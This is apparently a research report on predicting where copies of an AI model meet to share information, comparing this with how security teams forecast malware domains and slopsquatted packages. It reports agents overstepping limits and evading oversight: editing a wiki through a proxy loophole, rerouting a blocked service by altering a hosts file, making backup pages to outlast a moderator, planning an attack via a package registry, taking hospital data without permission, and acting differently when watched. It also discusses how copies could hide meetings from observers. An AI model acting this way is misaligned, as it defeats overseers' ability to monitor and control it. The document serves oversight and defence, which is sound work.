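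This explanation works only if the agents were in training, because a model's weights don't change during a test. Von Arx and colleagues are unsure whether the agents were in training or being tested, while De Marzo and colleagues describe the task as a test. A newly trained version of the model could explain the jump on 16 June, but OpenAI could also have launched more agents or a new set of tasks that day.

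Mowshowitz argues that the backup pages on the wiki explain the origin of a "zz" prefix that was left unexplained in the Hugging Face case. If so, a habit may have passed from one swarm to the other through training or messages. But many people would type "zz" to put a file at the end of a list, so two swarms could easily have come up with it separately.

The explanations predict different things, and OpenAI could check most of them:

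| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shared defaults | Fresh copies without web search name DSEwiki or its software when they need a place to write |
| Few usable sites | Agents try many sites in different orders and fail at most of them |
| Search | Agents enter similar queries and find the wiki near the top of the results |
| Notes from other agents | Agents read the wiki's address somewhere else before their first visit |
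| Training | Later versions of the model go straight to the wiki, while earlier versions don't |

The agents' written reasoning would be especially helpful, but OpenAI holds it and only the agents' posts are public. The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Some agents probably found a few old wikis by searching and by using what they knew about the software, and the notes they left then attracted others. If that is right, an overseer in May could have predicted the type of site but would have had trouble predicting that DSEwiki would become the main one.

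On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October, its public list had grown to 19 incidents, most from May or June. The cases Forlini describes in detail, such as an agent downloading 24 years of hospital data without permission, involve individual agents, so they don't help explain how a swarm chose a wiki.

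OpenAI says it has responded to these incidents by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and by extending its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of that traffic. Agents in those settings should no longer be able to meet on a public wiki, but they may still share internal systems, as the agents on the package registry did.

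## Testing the forecast and recognising when it fails

The researchers who found DSEwiki with Kimi's help had one striking success, but it is unclear how many wrong leads they followed first. An overseer can avoid this doubt by writing down the whole forecast, with a predicted share for every place, before running the test. Tan and colleagues did this for their mixed swarms. The test needs new runs because some places reach the top of the original sample by luck, and a forecast looks more accurate than it is on the data it came from.

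### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure is top-k coverage, the share of new choices that fall on the first k places on the list. The overseer should set k in advance to the number of places they could watch. Coverage depends only on the order of the list, so a forecast that gives the top place a 30% probability scores the same as one that gives it 90%.

The log score takes the shares into account. For each run, the overseer looks up the share q that the forecast gave to the place the copy chose, takes its natural logarithm, and averages over all n runs:

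log score = (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) ÷ n

A forecast that was certain and right every time would score 0. All other scores are negative, and lower is worse. Overseers can expect the best score by writing the percentage they believe. For example, an overseer who thinks a place will attract 70% of choices can expect a score of −0.61 by writing 70%, −0.76 by writing 90% and −0.69 by writing 50%.

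If a copy chooses a place with a forecast share of zero, the log score is minus infinity. The forecast therefore needs an entry for "anywhere else", and the Good-Turing estimate is a sensible way to set its share.

A score means little without something to compare it with. One baseline is the guesses of a few people who haven't seen any runs about where copies would go. Another is a different model's response to the same prompt. The numbers in the following example are all invented.

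| File name | Overseer's forecast | People's guesses | Another model | 100 new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notes | 50% | 20% | 30% | 44 |
| log | 25% | 10% | 60% | 30 |
| messages | 15% | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| anywhere else | 10% | 20% | 5% | 16 |

The scores on the new runs are:

| Basis of the forecast | Coverage of top place | Coverage of top two | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's forecast | 44% | 74% | −1.28 |
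| People's guesses | 10% | 54% | −1.73 |
| Another model | 30% | 74% | −1.46 |

If an overseer can watch two names, sampling the right model does not help here, because the other model ranks the same two names highest. The overseer's own forecast is better for choosing a single name, and its predicted shares are closer to the true ones. Its lead of 0.18 over the other model is about two and a half times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 runs, the same lead would be only slightly larger than the standard error.

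The overseer can also calculate the expected score if the forecast is right. With these shares it is −1.21, and the result for 100 runs would typically vary by about 0.06. The actual score of −1.28 is a little low, but not low enough to be a concern. A score of −1.6 would mean that something was wrong.

### When the prompt or the model changes

A forecast can do well on new test runs and badly on real work because the prompts differ. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, measured how much a single sentence can matter. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of copies using it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. A daily message named the road that was less crowded the day before. In some runs, it also warned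 that many drivers were expected to see the message and switch to that road, which might then become congested.

An average of 54% of copies chose the named road without the warning, compared with 4% with it. An overseer who had sampled without the warning and forecast a 54% share for copies that received it would have scored −0.77, worse than the −0.69 from assuming an even split. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated drivers who learned from travel times alone, so the prediction from this baseline is the same with and without the warning. One rephrased warning kept nearly all copies on the same road, while another had a weaker effect.

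If the forecast was sampled with a different prompt from the one used in real work, it will score well on test runs but poorly on work logs from the same period. Sampling again with the exact prompt used in real work should remove the difference in scores.

Updating the model can have an equally large effect. When Ezaki and colleagues ran the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting, only 5% of copies chose the named road, even without the warning. The older model's choices also varied with its reasoning setting. Under the warning, 6% of its copies chose the named road with reasoning off, 26% with low effort and 21% with medium.

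After an update, steady scores are likely to drop across many tasks at once. The overseer can catch this early by running a fixed set of prompts on each new version. The same prompts can also reveal a change that the provider hasn't announced.

### When copies share information that the overseer lacks

Copies may all have read a file, web page or note that the overseer doesn't know about. Suppose, in the invented example, that 60 of 100 working copies choose the file name "batch-0417", which never came up in testing, and the other 40 choose as before. The forecast becomes worse, because coverage of the top two names from testing falls from 74% to about 30%, even though the match probability rises from about 0.29 to 0.41.

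A changed prompt can produce the same pattern, but in that case a new sample drawn with the working prompt will reproduce the unexpected choice. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something the copies came across while working. The overseer can compare pairs of copies that opened the same file with pairs that didn't. If the pairs that opened the same file match far more often, the file is a likely source. If the copies' earliest choices fit the forecast and later ones drift away from it, precedent is the more likely explanation.

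Some malware depends on this kind of gap, by computing its meeting places from a value that defenders can't know in advance.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently in the overseer's runs because it suspects they are a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

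A model can notice a test without acting differently because of it. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 contains little about how much awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a forecaster would need to know what the model would have chosen if it had not noticed the test.

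To test whether suspecting a test changes where copies meet, an overseer could run a task with and without a sentence saying that a monitor is watching, then compare both the choices and the share of copies that post. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they were told that a monitor was watching. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is less informative. If 96% of runs mention a test, only 12 of 300 runs don't, and in some of those the model may have suspected one without writing it down.

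This failure is the most likely explanation when test runs agree with each other but differ from the logs, even though the prompt, model and files are the same. I expect it to affect forecasts of posting rates more than forecasts of page titles.

A copy that suspects it is being tested has a reason to obey a rule against posting, but little reason to change the title it would give a post. Suspicion doesn't make the forecast less accurate if it is equally common and has the same effect in testing and in real work.

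### Hide-and-seek

Copies that expect to be watched may avoid the places where they think an observer will look. The standard model of this is hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins if the two players' choices match and the hider wins if they differ. In *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games*, Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller (1997) had one person hide a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and let another person open only one box to find it.

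In theory, both players should choose at random, with a 25% chance for each box, because an opponent could exploit any other pattern. The results below come from *Fatal Attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007), which reanalysed this experiment together with related ones, including two by Rubinstein and Tversky that used other labels.

| Labels | Player | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
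| A, B, A, A | 53 hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| A, B, A, A | 62 seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |
| A, A, B, A | 189 hiders | 22% | 35% | 19% | 25% |
| A, A, B, A | 85 seekers | 13% | 51% | 21% | 15% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 187 hiders | 25% | 22% | 36% | 18% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 84 seekers | 20% | 18% | 48% | 14% |

When four boxes are labelled A, B, A and A, the B and the two end boxes stand out. The least conspicuous is box 3, the A in the middle, and both hiders and seekers chose it most often. Multiplying the hiders' and seekers' shares for each box and adding the results gives a seeker a 32% chance of finding the prize. A seeker who knew the hiders' shares and always opened box 3 would find it 40% of the time, so an observer would do better by counting past choices than by guessing as the seekers did.

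Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that people were avoiding the ends without thinking through what their opponent would do. Crawford and Iriberri disagree, and propose a model in which players reason in levels, starting from an imaginary player who favours conspicuous boxes. A level-1 hider avoids those boxes and picks the middle A, and a level-2 seeker expects this and looks there. Level-2 hiders and level-3 seekers pick the middle A half of the time, and everyone else avoids it. They estimated that 19% of players were at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. Leaving out random errors, this puts 35% of hiders and 44% of seekers on the middle A, so the model explains why seekers chose it more often.

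They also estimated the model on one version of the game and used it to predict results in the other five. It fitted the original data slightly worse than four rival models but predicted the new data better than three of them. An overseer who picks a forecasting method by how well it fits old samples could therefore make the wrong choice.

The level-k explanation remains disputed. *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (Crawford, 2018) responds to critics who argued that the model doesn't carry over to other games. *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model* (Wolff, 2017) measured which boxes stand out in four experiments, instead of assuming it, and found that the model failed to explain people's choices when it used those measurements. In another paper, Wolff (2017) asked people which option they would pick in a lottery. A simple rule based on their answers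 fitted the data better than the existing models and also explained the seekers' advantage. This suggests that an overseer should measure what copies pick freely, even when predicting what they would pick under observation.

### Why hiding from an observer also hides from a partner

Copies that want to meet unobserved have a harder problem than a hider, because another copy has to find the place. In the experiment with boxes labelled A, B, A and A, two hiders would have picked the same box 32% of the time, and a seeker would have found the prize equally often. If a partner knows no more than the observer, a choice that is harder for the observer to guess is usually harder for the partner too.

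The match probability makes this precise. Let p₁ be the share of the most popular place. Each squared share in the sum is at most p₁ times the share itself, and the shares add up to 1, so

match probability = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + … ≤ p₁

If two copies match half of the time, at least half of all copies must choose the most popular place. An observer who knows how often each place is chosen can therefore find at least half of the copies by watching that place. If the most popular place attracted only 1% of choices, the copies would be spread over at least 100 places, and two of them would match at most 1% of the time.

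This limit doesn't apply to an observer who lacks information the copies share. Suppose copies are split equally among 100 jobs, and each copy titles its page with its job number. Two copies on the same job always match, but an overseer who doesn't know the job can give each title only a 1% chance, for a log score of −4.6. An overseer who knows the job number can score 0. The overseer should therefore record what each copy has read and make a separate forecast for each group with the same information. A company that supplies the prompts and files can do much of this from its own records, but an outside investigator usually can't.

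### Whether copies avoid the obvious choice together

Without shared information, avoiding the obvious place protects copies from an observer only if they scatter. In the road game, they moved together. Ezaki and colleagues warned every copy about the same road, so all had the same reason to avoid it, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. At a typical split of 47 to 3, a copy on the crowded road could have cut its time from 95 to 26 minutes if it alone had switched, but few did, even after 100 rounds. The copies stayed together even though each remembered its own last five days and so had a different history.

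People varied more than the copies did. In groups of 20, 98 of 100 copies followed the tip in fewer than 10% of rounds under the warning, compared with 11 of 120 people. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so traffic stayed nearly balanced between the roads.

People who shared the roads with copies learned to predict them. In groups of 15 copies and 5 people, 91% of the people's choices were for the road that the copies avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, and the copies averaged 80. The people did this without knowing how many copies were playing. Their average guess was that copies made up 63% to 69% of their group, whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%.

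Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer from it about meeting places. Every prompt told copies to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the named road. There were also only two roads, so all the copies that avoided one had to take the other, whereas copies that avoid a popular wiki could go to thousands of other sites. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment with open-ended questions is a better guide. Copies rewarded for differing still matched far more often than people did, though how often depended on the model.

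In the road game, the size of the effect also depended on the model. The warning lowered the share of copies choosing the named road from 26% to 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 24% to 13% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but neither model's copies settled on one road as firmly as GPT-5.4 mini's did. Travel times also depended on how many copies saw the warning. When 5 of 20 GPT copies received it and the rest saw only the previous day's travel times, the average journey took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no copy received it and 95 when all did.

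An overseer can measure the same thing for meeting places by sampling twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an added sentence saying that someone is watching the most popular place. If fewer copies choose that place but the match probability stays high, the copies have moved together, and the overseer can see where in the second sample. If the match probability also falls, the copies have scattered, and a short list of places will cover fewer of them.

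## How security teams predict and take over malware domains

Security teams predicted meeting places long before companies ran large groups of language models. A botnet is a group of computers, called bots, infected with the same malware. Each bot has to find the server its operator uses to send instructions. Older malware carried a fixed list of a few dozen domain names, which defenders learned to block, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). Malware authors then started using domain generation algorithms (DGAs), which compute a changing list of names. Defenders who recover the algorithm can compute the same names and take them over first.

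### How bots and their operator find each other

A DGA uses a fixed rule to turn a starting value, the seed, into domain names. The seed is often the date, because every machine can look it up. For example, a simple DGA could make three-letter names from the day of the year, d, and the name's position on that day's list, i. The remainders after dividing 7d + i, 11d + 3i and 5d + 7i by 26 give the three letters, numbered from a = 0 to z = 25. On 5 March, day 64 of a non-leap year, the first name has the remainders 7, 5 and 15, which spell "hfp". The second name is "iiw", and the next day's list starts with "oqu".

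The names look random, but anyone who knows the rule can work out the list for any future date. The operator does this in advance, registers one of the names and points it at a server. On that date, every bot computes the list and tries the names until a server gives the reply it expects. If someone blocks the name, the operator can register another from the list. To take down the botnet, defenders must register every name on the list, because the operator needs only one (UC Santa Barbara lecture slides, 2013).

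Some malware tries only a short list of domain names. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the bots of Torpig, malware that stole bank details, found their server. They first tried one name for the week, with endings such as .com, .net and .biz. If that failed, they tried a name for the day with the same endings, then a few fixed names. Every bot produced the same names in the same order.

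A defender who owns the right domain can't always control the infected computers. Conficker, a worm that spread to millions of Windows computers from November 2008, accepted new code only if it carried a valid digital signature. Presumably only the worm's author had the secret key needed to sign code (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). Torpig's protection was weaker, so researchers could imitate its server.

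### How defenders get there first

The defence has five steps:

1. Take the malware apart to recover the algorithm.
2. Run the algorithm for future dates to get the names.
3. Remove the names that belong to innocent owners.
4. Register the remaining names, or ask the registries to block them.
5. Record which machines try to reach the registered names.

A registry, the organisation that runs a top-level domain such as .com or .cn, can block a name so that bots looking it up find nothing. Defenders can instead register the name and point it at a sinkhole, a server they control that receives the traffic meant for the malware's operator. A sinkhole cuts the bots off just as well and also reveals where the infected machines are, so internet providers can warn the owners.

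Counting the internet addresses that contact a sinkhole can overstate the number of infected machines. In ten days, Stone-Gross and colleagues recorded contact from 1,247,642 addresses, but the identifiers that Torpig sent showed only 182,914 bots. Many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, and one infected machine had 694 of them in that time. Automated programs that scan the web also contact sinkholes, so some addresses don't belong to infected machines.

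Defenders often seize domains before criminals have used them. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers six years of domain seizures. Of 608,557 domains that had pointed to a sinkhole, 64% did so from their first appearance in the records. Nearly all of the domains seized this early appear to have come from DGAs.

The defence works only as long as somebody keeps paying to register the domain names. In late 2008, the security company FireEye registered names before the operators of Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets, could do so. It stopped after about two weeks because of the cost, and the operators regained control.

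### Conficker

The same problem came up again within weeks, on a larger scale. Conficker's author released several variants, three of which relied on domain names in different ways:

| Variant | First seen | Names per day | Names each bot tried per day | Top-level domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 250 | 5 |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 250 | 8 |
| C | February 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | 500 | about 110 |

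Researchers recovered the algorithm of variant A fairly easily, and several began registering its names by hand. One company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. On 28 January 2009, it asked for help from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. Within a week, Microsoft, ICANN, several registries and some researchers had met in Atlanta and agreed that researchers would compute the lists of names and the registries would block them. ICANN waived its fees. The group became the Conficker Working Group, and by 12 February it had registered every name that the bots would try over the next ten days.

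Some names on the lists already had owners. The list for 13 March included a domain that belonged to Southwest Airlines. Connections from millions of bots could have slowed or disabled the airline's website, so the company redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes. Other names belonged to smaller websites, to researchers working on their own, or to malware authors who were already using them. The group had to investigate each case. It shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake and restored them when the owners complained. According to some analysts, China's registry took over names that already had owners without checking who the owners were.

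Variant C appeared in late February. Its author had evidently followed the group's work, because the new version produced 200 times as many names and spread them over the domains of more than 100 countries. At market prices of $5 to $10 a name, registering them all would have cost between $91 million and $183 million a year.

The volume also made defenders more likely to miss a name. If they overlook each name with probability e, they block all n names with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A team that overlooks one name in 10,000 would block all 250 names on about 98% of days, but all 50,000 on fewer than 1% of days.

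However, the longer list also reduced the harm from each name the defenders missed. Bots running variants A and B tried every name, so the operator could reach all the bots that were online through a single missed name. Bots running variant C each tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If they picked those names at random, the operator could reach just 1% of the bots that day through one missed name, and would need 69 names to reach half of them.

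The group had less than three weeks to prepare for 1 April. Researchers had analysed the new variant by 8 March, and several members later said a six-month analysis would have come far too late. ICANN sent each country's registry its own list of names. Most registries cooperated, but some would not block names without a court order. Even a day's delay can be too long when the list changes daily.

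Meanwhile, the group made mistakes with the much shorter lists for the older variants. In March it failed to register two or three names (The Rendon Group's review gives both numbers), and the author used the gap to upgrade more machines to variant C. Nearly a million machines eventually received the upgrade.

On 1 April, after weeks of alarming news coverage, the group blocked all the names and nothing happened. A week later, the author reached the upgraded machines without using any domain names. Variant C let infected machines pass files directly to each other, and a new variant, E, spread this way. Variant E installed a program that sent spam and another that tried to sell fake antivirus software. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names had only been a distraction.

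The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group for its review, and nearly all of them said the working group had kept the author from controlling the botnet. This is fair for variants A and B, which were on most of the infected machines, but variant E shows that it was only partly true for variant C. The members were also assessing their own work, and nobody knows how hard the author was trying. According to the review, the publicity alone may have scared the author off.

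The members judged the cleanup of infected computers much more harshly, and some called it an "absolute failure". At least five million machines were still infected a year after the worm appeared. Nobody had identified the author, and many volunteers were worn out. When asked what they would have done differently, members most often said they would have prepared for a longer effort.

Piscitello, who worked on ICANN's security team, concluded that blocking names in advance does not scale, because a malware author can lengthen the list far more easily than defenders can cover it. By the time of the review, the group was registering names months ahead and rechecking the list just before each day began.

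### Seeds that nobody knows in advance

A malware author can also defeat advance registration by using a seed that doesn't exist yet. Torpig's operators tried this in 2009, after researchers had taken over their botnet.

The takeover was possible because the operators rarely registered names far in advance. Stone-Gross and colleagues registered the .com and .net names for the three weeks from 25 January and set up a server that the bots accepted as genuine. They collected almost 70 gigabytes of data, much of it stolen passwords and bank details. On 4 February, the operators used a separate channel to send the bots a new version of the malware with a different algorithm, ending the researchers' control after ten days.

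The botnet was about as large that November as it had been during the takeover, with roughly 50,000 machines online at a time. A takeover might still be able to damage a botnet, though. The researchers chose not to send a command that would remove the malware, because they worried about unpredictable effects on the victims' computers.

The unpredictable seed came a few months later, in a different part of the operation. Torpig spread through hacked web pages, which sent visitors to a site that infected their computers. A DGA generated that site's name. In *Big up to torpig authors*, a post to a security mailing list, Biehn (2009) quotes the Santa Barbara researchers' discovery that the DGA had begun to use Twitter's search trends as well as the date. According to eWeek's *Twitter – Sinowal Distribution on the Rise*, which calls Torpig "Sinowal", a script on the hacked page fetched the trends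 through the visitor's browser.

Nobody can compute next month's domain names until that month's trends appear, so defenders who know the algorithm have to wait and then register the name before the operator does.

The trends supplied only one byte of the seed, though, and a byte has 256 possible values. If each value gives one name, defenders could register all 256 candidates for a date in advance, for $1,280 to $2,560 at the same prices. They may also be able to guess the value, because the top trend can stay the same for days, as Lamb (2009) noted of "Swine Flu" in a reply to Biehn's post. An unpredictable seed therefore protects an operator only if it has many possible values and changes often.

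### Keeping a sinkhole running

Bots keep calling for as long as their machines stay infected, which can be many years. *Does the DGA work?* (Ziegast, 2021) describes the Conficker sinkhole 12 years after the worm appeared. The part that covered variants A and B was still receiving about 500 calls a second. Every December, Ziegast prepared the following year's names for the registries, but only two of the 110 registries involved with variant C were still taking part. He and his colleagues had given up on containing variant C and used the sinkhole to find infected machines.

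The lists he had inherited ran out at the end of 2020, because nobody had expected to need them for longer. He obtained two programs for generating new ones, which produced the same names for variants A and B but different names for variant C. He suspected that one program gave wrong names because it ran on an operating system that handled decimal numbers slightly differently from Windows. Even a forecast computed from the malware's own algorithm may therefore need checking against what real bots do.

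Someone else can also take over a neglected sinkhole. Every domain has a record of the name server that directs its traffic, and name servers have their own domain names. The Conficker Working Group used three name servers for its sinkhole, and Alowaisheq and colleagues found that the name servers' domains had expired in February 2011. Anyone could buy those domains and control where the bots connected. When a new owner registered the first one in May, 88,392 seized domains still relied on it. In July 2018, 29,677 still relied on the name servers whose domains had expired.

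It isn't clear what the new owners did with the calls, though one of them set up new addresses under a seized domain. Conficker's signature check should have stopped them from sending the bots new code. But they could have learned which machines were infected, and a criminal could use such a list to find easy targets.

The FBI made a mistake similar to the Conficker group's. It had seized a domain in 2012 and managed it through an Amazon service. The agency later closed its account but left the domain pointing at Amazon's name servers. Alowaisheq and colleagues set up the domain in the same service and, after several attempts, got one of those servers assigned to them. They then redirected the domain to their own machine. They also found that anyone could already buy 14% of the domains seized in the previous ten months, even though owners of infected machines often take longer than that to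 clean them.

### How copies of a model differ from bots

Copies of a model can find each other much as bots find their operator, by starting from something they share. The weights correspond to the algorithm, and the prompt and date correspond to the seed. If copies had identical prompts and always took the most probable next piece of text, they would nearly always choose the same name. Even then, small differences in computation could change the result, as they did for Ziegast's lists and for copies of Qwen3-32B on different hosts.

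| | Bots with a DGA | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| What they share | Algorithm | Weights |
| Input | Seed, often the date | Prompt, date and anything the copy has read |
| Output | Exact list of names | Probability for each name |
| Way to forecast it | Run the algorithm once for each date | Run the model many times |
| When a name is blocked | Try the next name on the list | Possibly think of a new place |

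A security team with a correct list from a DGA knows which names the bots will try, but an overseer with correct probabilities for copies still can't be sure what they will choose. In the first round of the quiz game, 76% of Gemma's titles followed one pattern and 24% followed another. An overseer who had forecast exactly these shares would still have averaged a log score of −0.55.

In another respect, the copies' meeting places are easier to cover. All the names from a DGA are equally useful to the operator, who can pick any that the defenders missed. Copies without an operator to direct them tend to gather at places that stand out to them, so a short list can cover most meetings between pairs. Nobody designed these preferences to evade an overseer, whereas Conficker's author rewrote its algorithm specifically to defeat the defenders.

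However, copies of a model can adapt much faster than bots. A bot can't use domains outside its list until the operator sends it new code. Conficker's author took about three months to get from variant A to variant C, and Torpig's operators took ten days to replace their algorithm after the takeover. The agent on DSEwiki didn't need a new version of the model to make a backup page that would outlast the moderator's deletions.

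Information that only the copies have makes their meeting place harder to predict, as Twitter trends did for Torpig's domains. Defenders could list all 256 values of Torpig's missing byte, but nobody can list everything a copy might read during a long task. A company that runs the copies has their prompts and files, but an outside investigator may have neither, which would leave them worse off than defenders who have a sample of the malware.

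Bots and copies also differ in what they accept at the meeting place. A Conficker bot that reached the wrong server would reject any code without the malware author's digital signature. The copies in the quiz game could not check who had written a note and sometimes answered with another copy's guess.

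## Choosing whether to close, occupy or watch a predicted place

Security teams that predicted malware domains could block them or turn them into sinkholes. An overseer who can predict where copies would meet can do much the same. A developer or operator can also change the copies' surroundings, prompts or training.

| Response | Main cost | What the overseer learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
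| Remove write access altogether | Copies lose tools they may need | Which attempts to write the sandbox blocked | Copies find a way to write that nobody knew about |
| Close the predicted place | Little on the overseer's own systems; elsewhere the owner has to agree | Failed attempts, if someone logs them | Copies move to another place |
| Occupy it quietly | Running the place for as long as copies might use it | Which copies write, when and what | Copies go on sharing, or notice that nobody answers |
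| Watch it | Reading the traffic | Whatever copies post in the open | The information has spread before anyone reacts |
| Write there first | Little | How copies react to the notes | The notes encourage copies to post |
| Make copies' defaults differ | Varied prompts or several models | Nothing directly | Large swarms still meet, in more places |
| Train the model to keep the rule | Training and testing | How often the model breaks the rule in tests | Copies break it in situations that training left out |

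### Removing write access

Where the work allows it, the best first step is to close every channel that lets one copy write something another can read. Copies would then have nowhere to meet, so it seems that an overseer could skip predicting which place they would have chosen.

But the overseer has to know every way of writing to a site, and OpenAI apparently didn't. In Willison's reconstruction of the DSEwiki case, the agents' web traffic went through a proxy, a program that checks each request before passing it on. The proxy refused the kinds of request that normally change a site, except to a short list of approved sites. It let ordinary page requests through, and those were enough to edit the wiki.

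An agent also found a second route by editing a file on its own machine that matches site names to internet addresses. The edit made a blocked data service appear under an approved name, so the proxy let the request pass. A forecast helps the overseer find such gaps, because the overseer can use it to choose which places to try writing to first.

Many jobs also require a place where several copies can write. Copies that build software together have to exchange files, and the agents that used the package registry as a message board needed it for their ordinary work. Outside investigators can't remove write access. So closing channels reduces the number of places a forecast has to cover, but rarely to zero.

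### What happens after the favourite place closes

Closing one place prevents meetings there, but the copies that would have used it may go somewhere else. The page titles that copies chose in the quiz game give a rough idea of how much this shift matters.

Let p₁ be the share of the favourite title and M the match probability. The other titles contribute M − p₁² to the match probability. Suppose that the copies that wanted the favourite spread over the other titles in proportion to their popularity. Each remaining share then grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p₁), so

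new match probability = (M − p₁²) ÷ (1 − p₁)²

Qwen3-8B chose its most common title 51% of the time. Closing that title would lower the match probability from 0.30 to between 0.15 and 0.17, depending on how the 21% of choices that went to the ten rarest titles were split among them. Gemma 3 27B chose only two titles, so closing one would send every copy to the other and raise the match probability from 0.64 to 1.

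| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite open | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Favourite closed, and copies that wanted it give up | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Favourite closed, and those copies spread over the other titles | 0.15 to 0.17 | 1 |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that copies know the favourite is closed before they choose, that their preferences among the other titles stay the same, that no copy thinks of a new title, and that none has seen another's notes. Gemma's copies might well come up with a third title. An overseer can find out whether they do by blocking the favourite in trial runs.

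Under these assumptions, closing the favourite raises the match probability whenever M is greater than p₁ ÷ (2 − p₁). This threshold is 0.35 for Qwen and 0.62 for Gemma, and only Gemma's M exceeds its threshold. Closing a place therefore backfires when the remaining copies largely agree on a second choice. An overseer who knows the second choice can close the favourite and occupy the second choice, where the copies will then gather.

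Even when closing a place works, it helps less in a large swarm. Suppose eight Qwen copies hold an answer and all post it, and the ten rarest titles are equally popular. A copy looking for the answer would find it about 71% of the time with the favourite open and about 60% with it closed. Closing the favourite roughly halves the chance that two given copies match, but the searching copy needs to match only one of the eight.

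Copies can also prepare for a closure, as the agents on DSEwiki did when they made backup pages that the moderator would reach last.

### Occupying or watching a place

Quiet occupation doesn't displace copies in the same way, because a copy that can save a note under the title it wanted has no reason to look for another. The title shares therefore stay the same, and the overseer knows where most meetings will happen. Someone who controlled only the favourite title would see about 87% of the meetings between pairs of Qwen copies and 91% between pairs of Gemma copies.

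An overseer who occupies a place then has to decide whether copies may read each other's notes. If they may, the overseer learns what they say, but they continue to share answers. If each copy sees only its own note, nothing spreads, but copies may notice that nobody else is there. Some Qwen3-8B copies in the quiz game gave up on the wiki after finding no note from another copy. They had no other site to try, but on the open internet copies might look for one, so occupying a place could still cause displacement.

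An occupier who lets messages through also takes on some responsibility for them. If agents start to plan an attack, as they did on the package registry, the overseer can't just keep recording messages. It is better to decide beforehand which messages would lead to stopping the copies and who can give the order. Occupation also needs upkeep, as the Conficker group's expired sinkhole domains showed.

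Watching a public place requires no control over it. Axios reported that volunteers searched for the wiki agents' odd names and phrases. They had no access to the model or the sites' servers. Watching is much more effective when the place's owner cooperates. According to *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, the wiki operator helped the researchers recover every edit from the server logs, including edits to pages the moderator had deleted.

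Logs show what happened, but often too late to prevent it. Agents on DSEwiki moved between pages so quickly that someone who checked the site once a day would usually have arrived after they had moved on. An overseer who wants to intervene needs an automatic alert.

### Package names that models invent

Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can register one of these names, upload malicious code and wait for people or coding agents to install it. Slopsquatting is the nearest precedent for occupying a meeting place, because the attacker has to predict a name that a model will choose.

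Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found 205,474 different invented names. They then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Of all the invented names, 81% were each invented by only one model. An overseer could therefore list many of one model's recurring names but would need to sample other models separately.

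*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and all five invented the same 104 names. The runs cost about $1,160, so this kind of forecast is cheap.

Forecasts can also come early enough to act on. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for web domains that models invent. It queried two models about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million web addresses. It predicted some invented domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them. In one case, an attacker used an AI coding assistant to build a phishing kit for a domain that Unit 42 had flagged 23 days earlier. These lead times cover only domains that attackers registered, so they don't show how many predicted domains attackers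 never registered.

Of the 2,282 package names that Churilov checked, someone had registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. A defender who had registered all 2,282 would have spent most of the effort on names that nobody else registered. But models still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and it would be sensible to secure those first.

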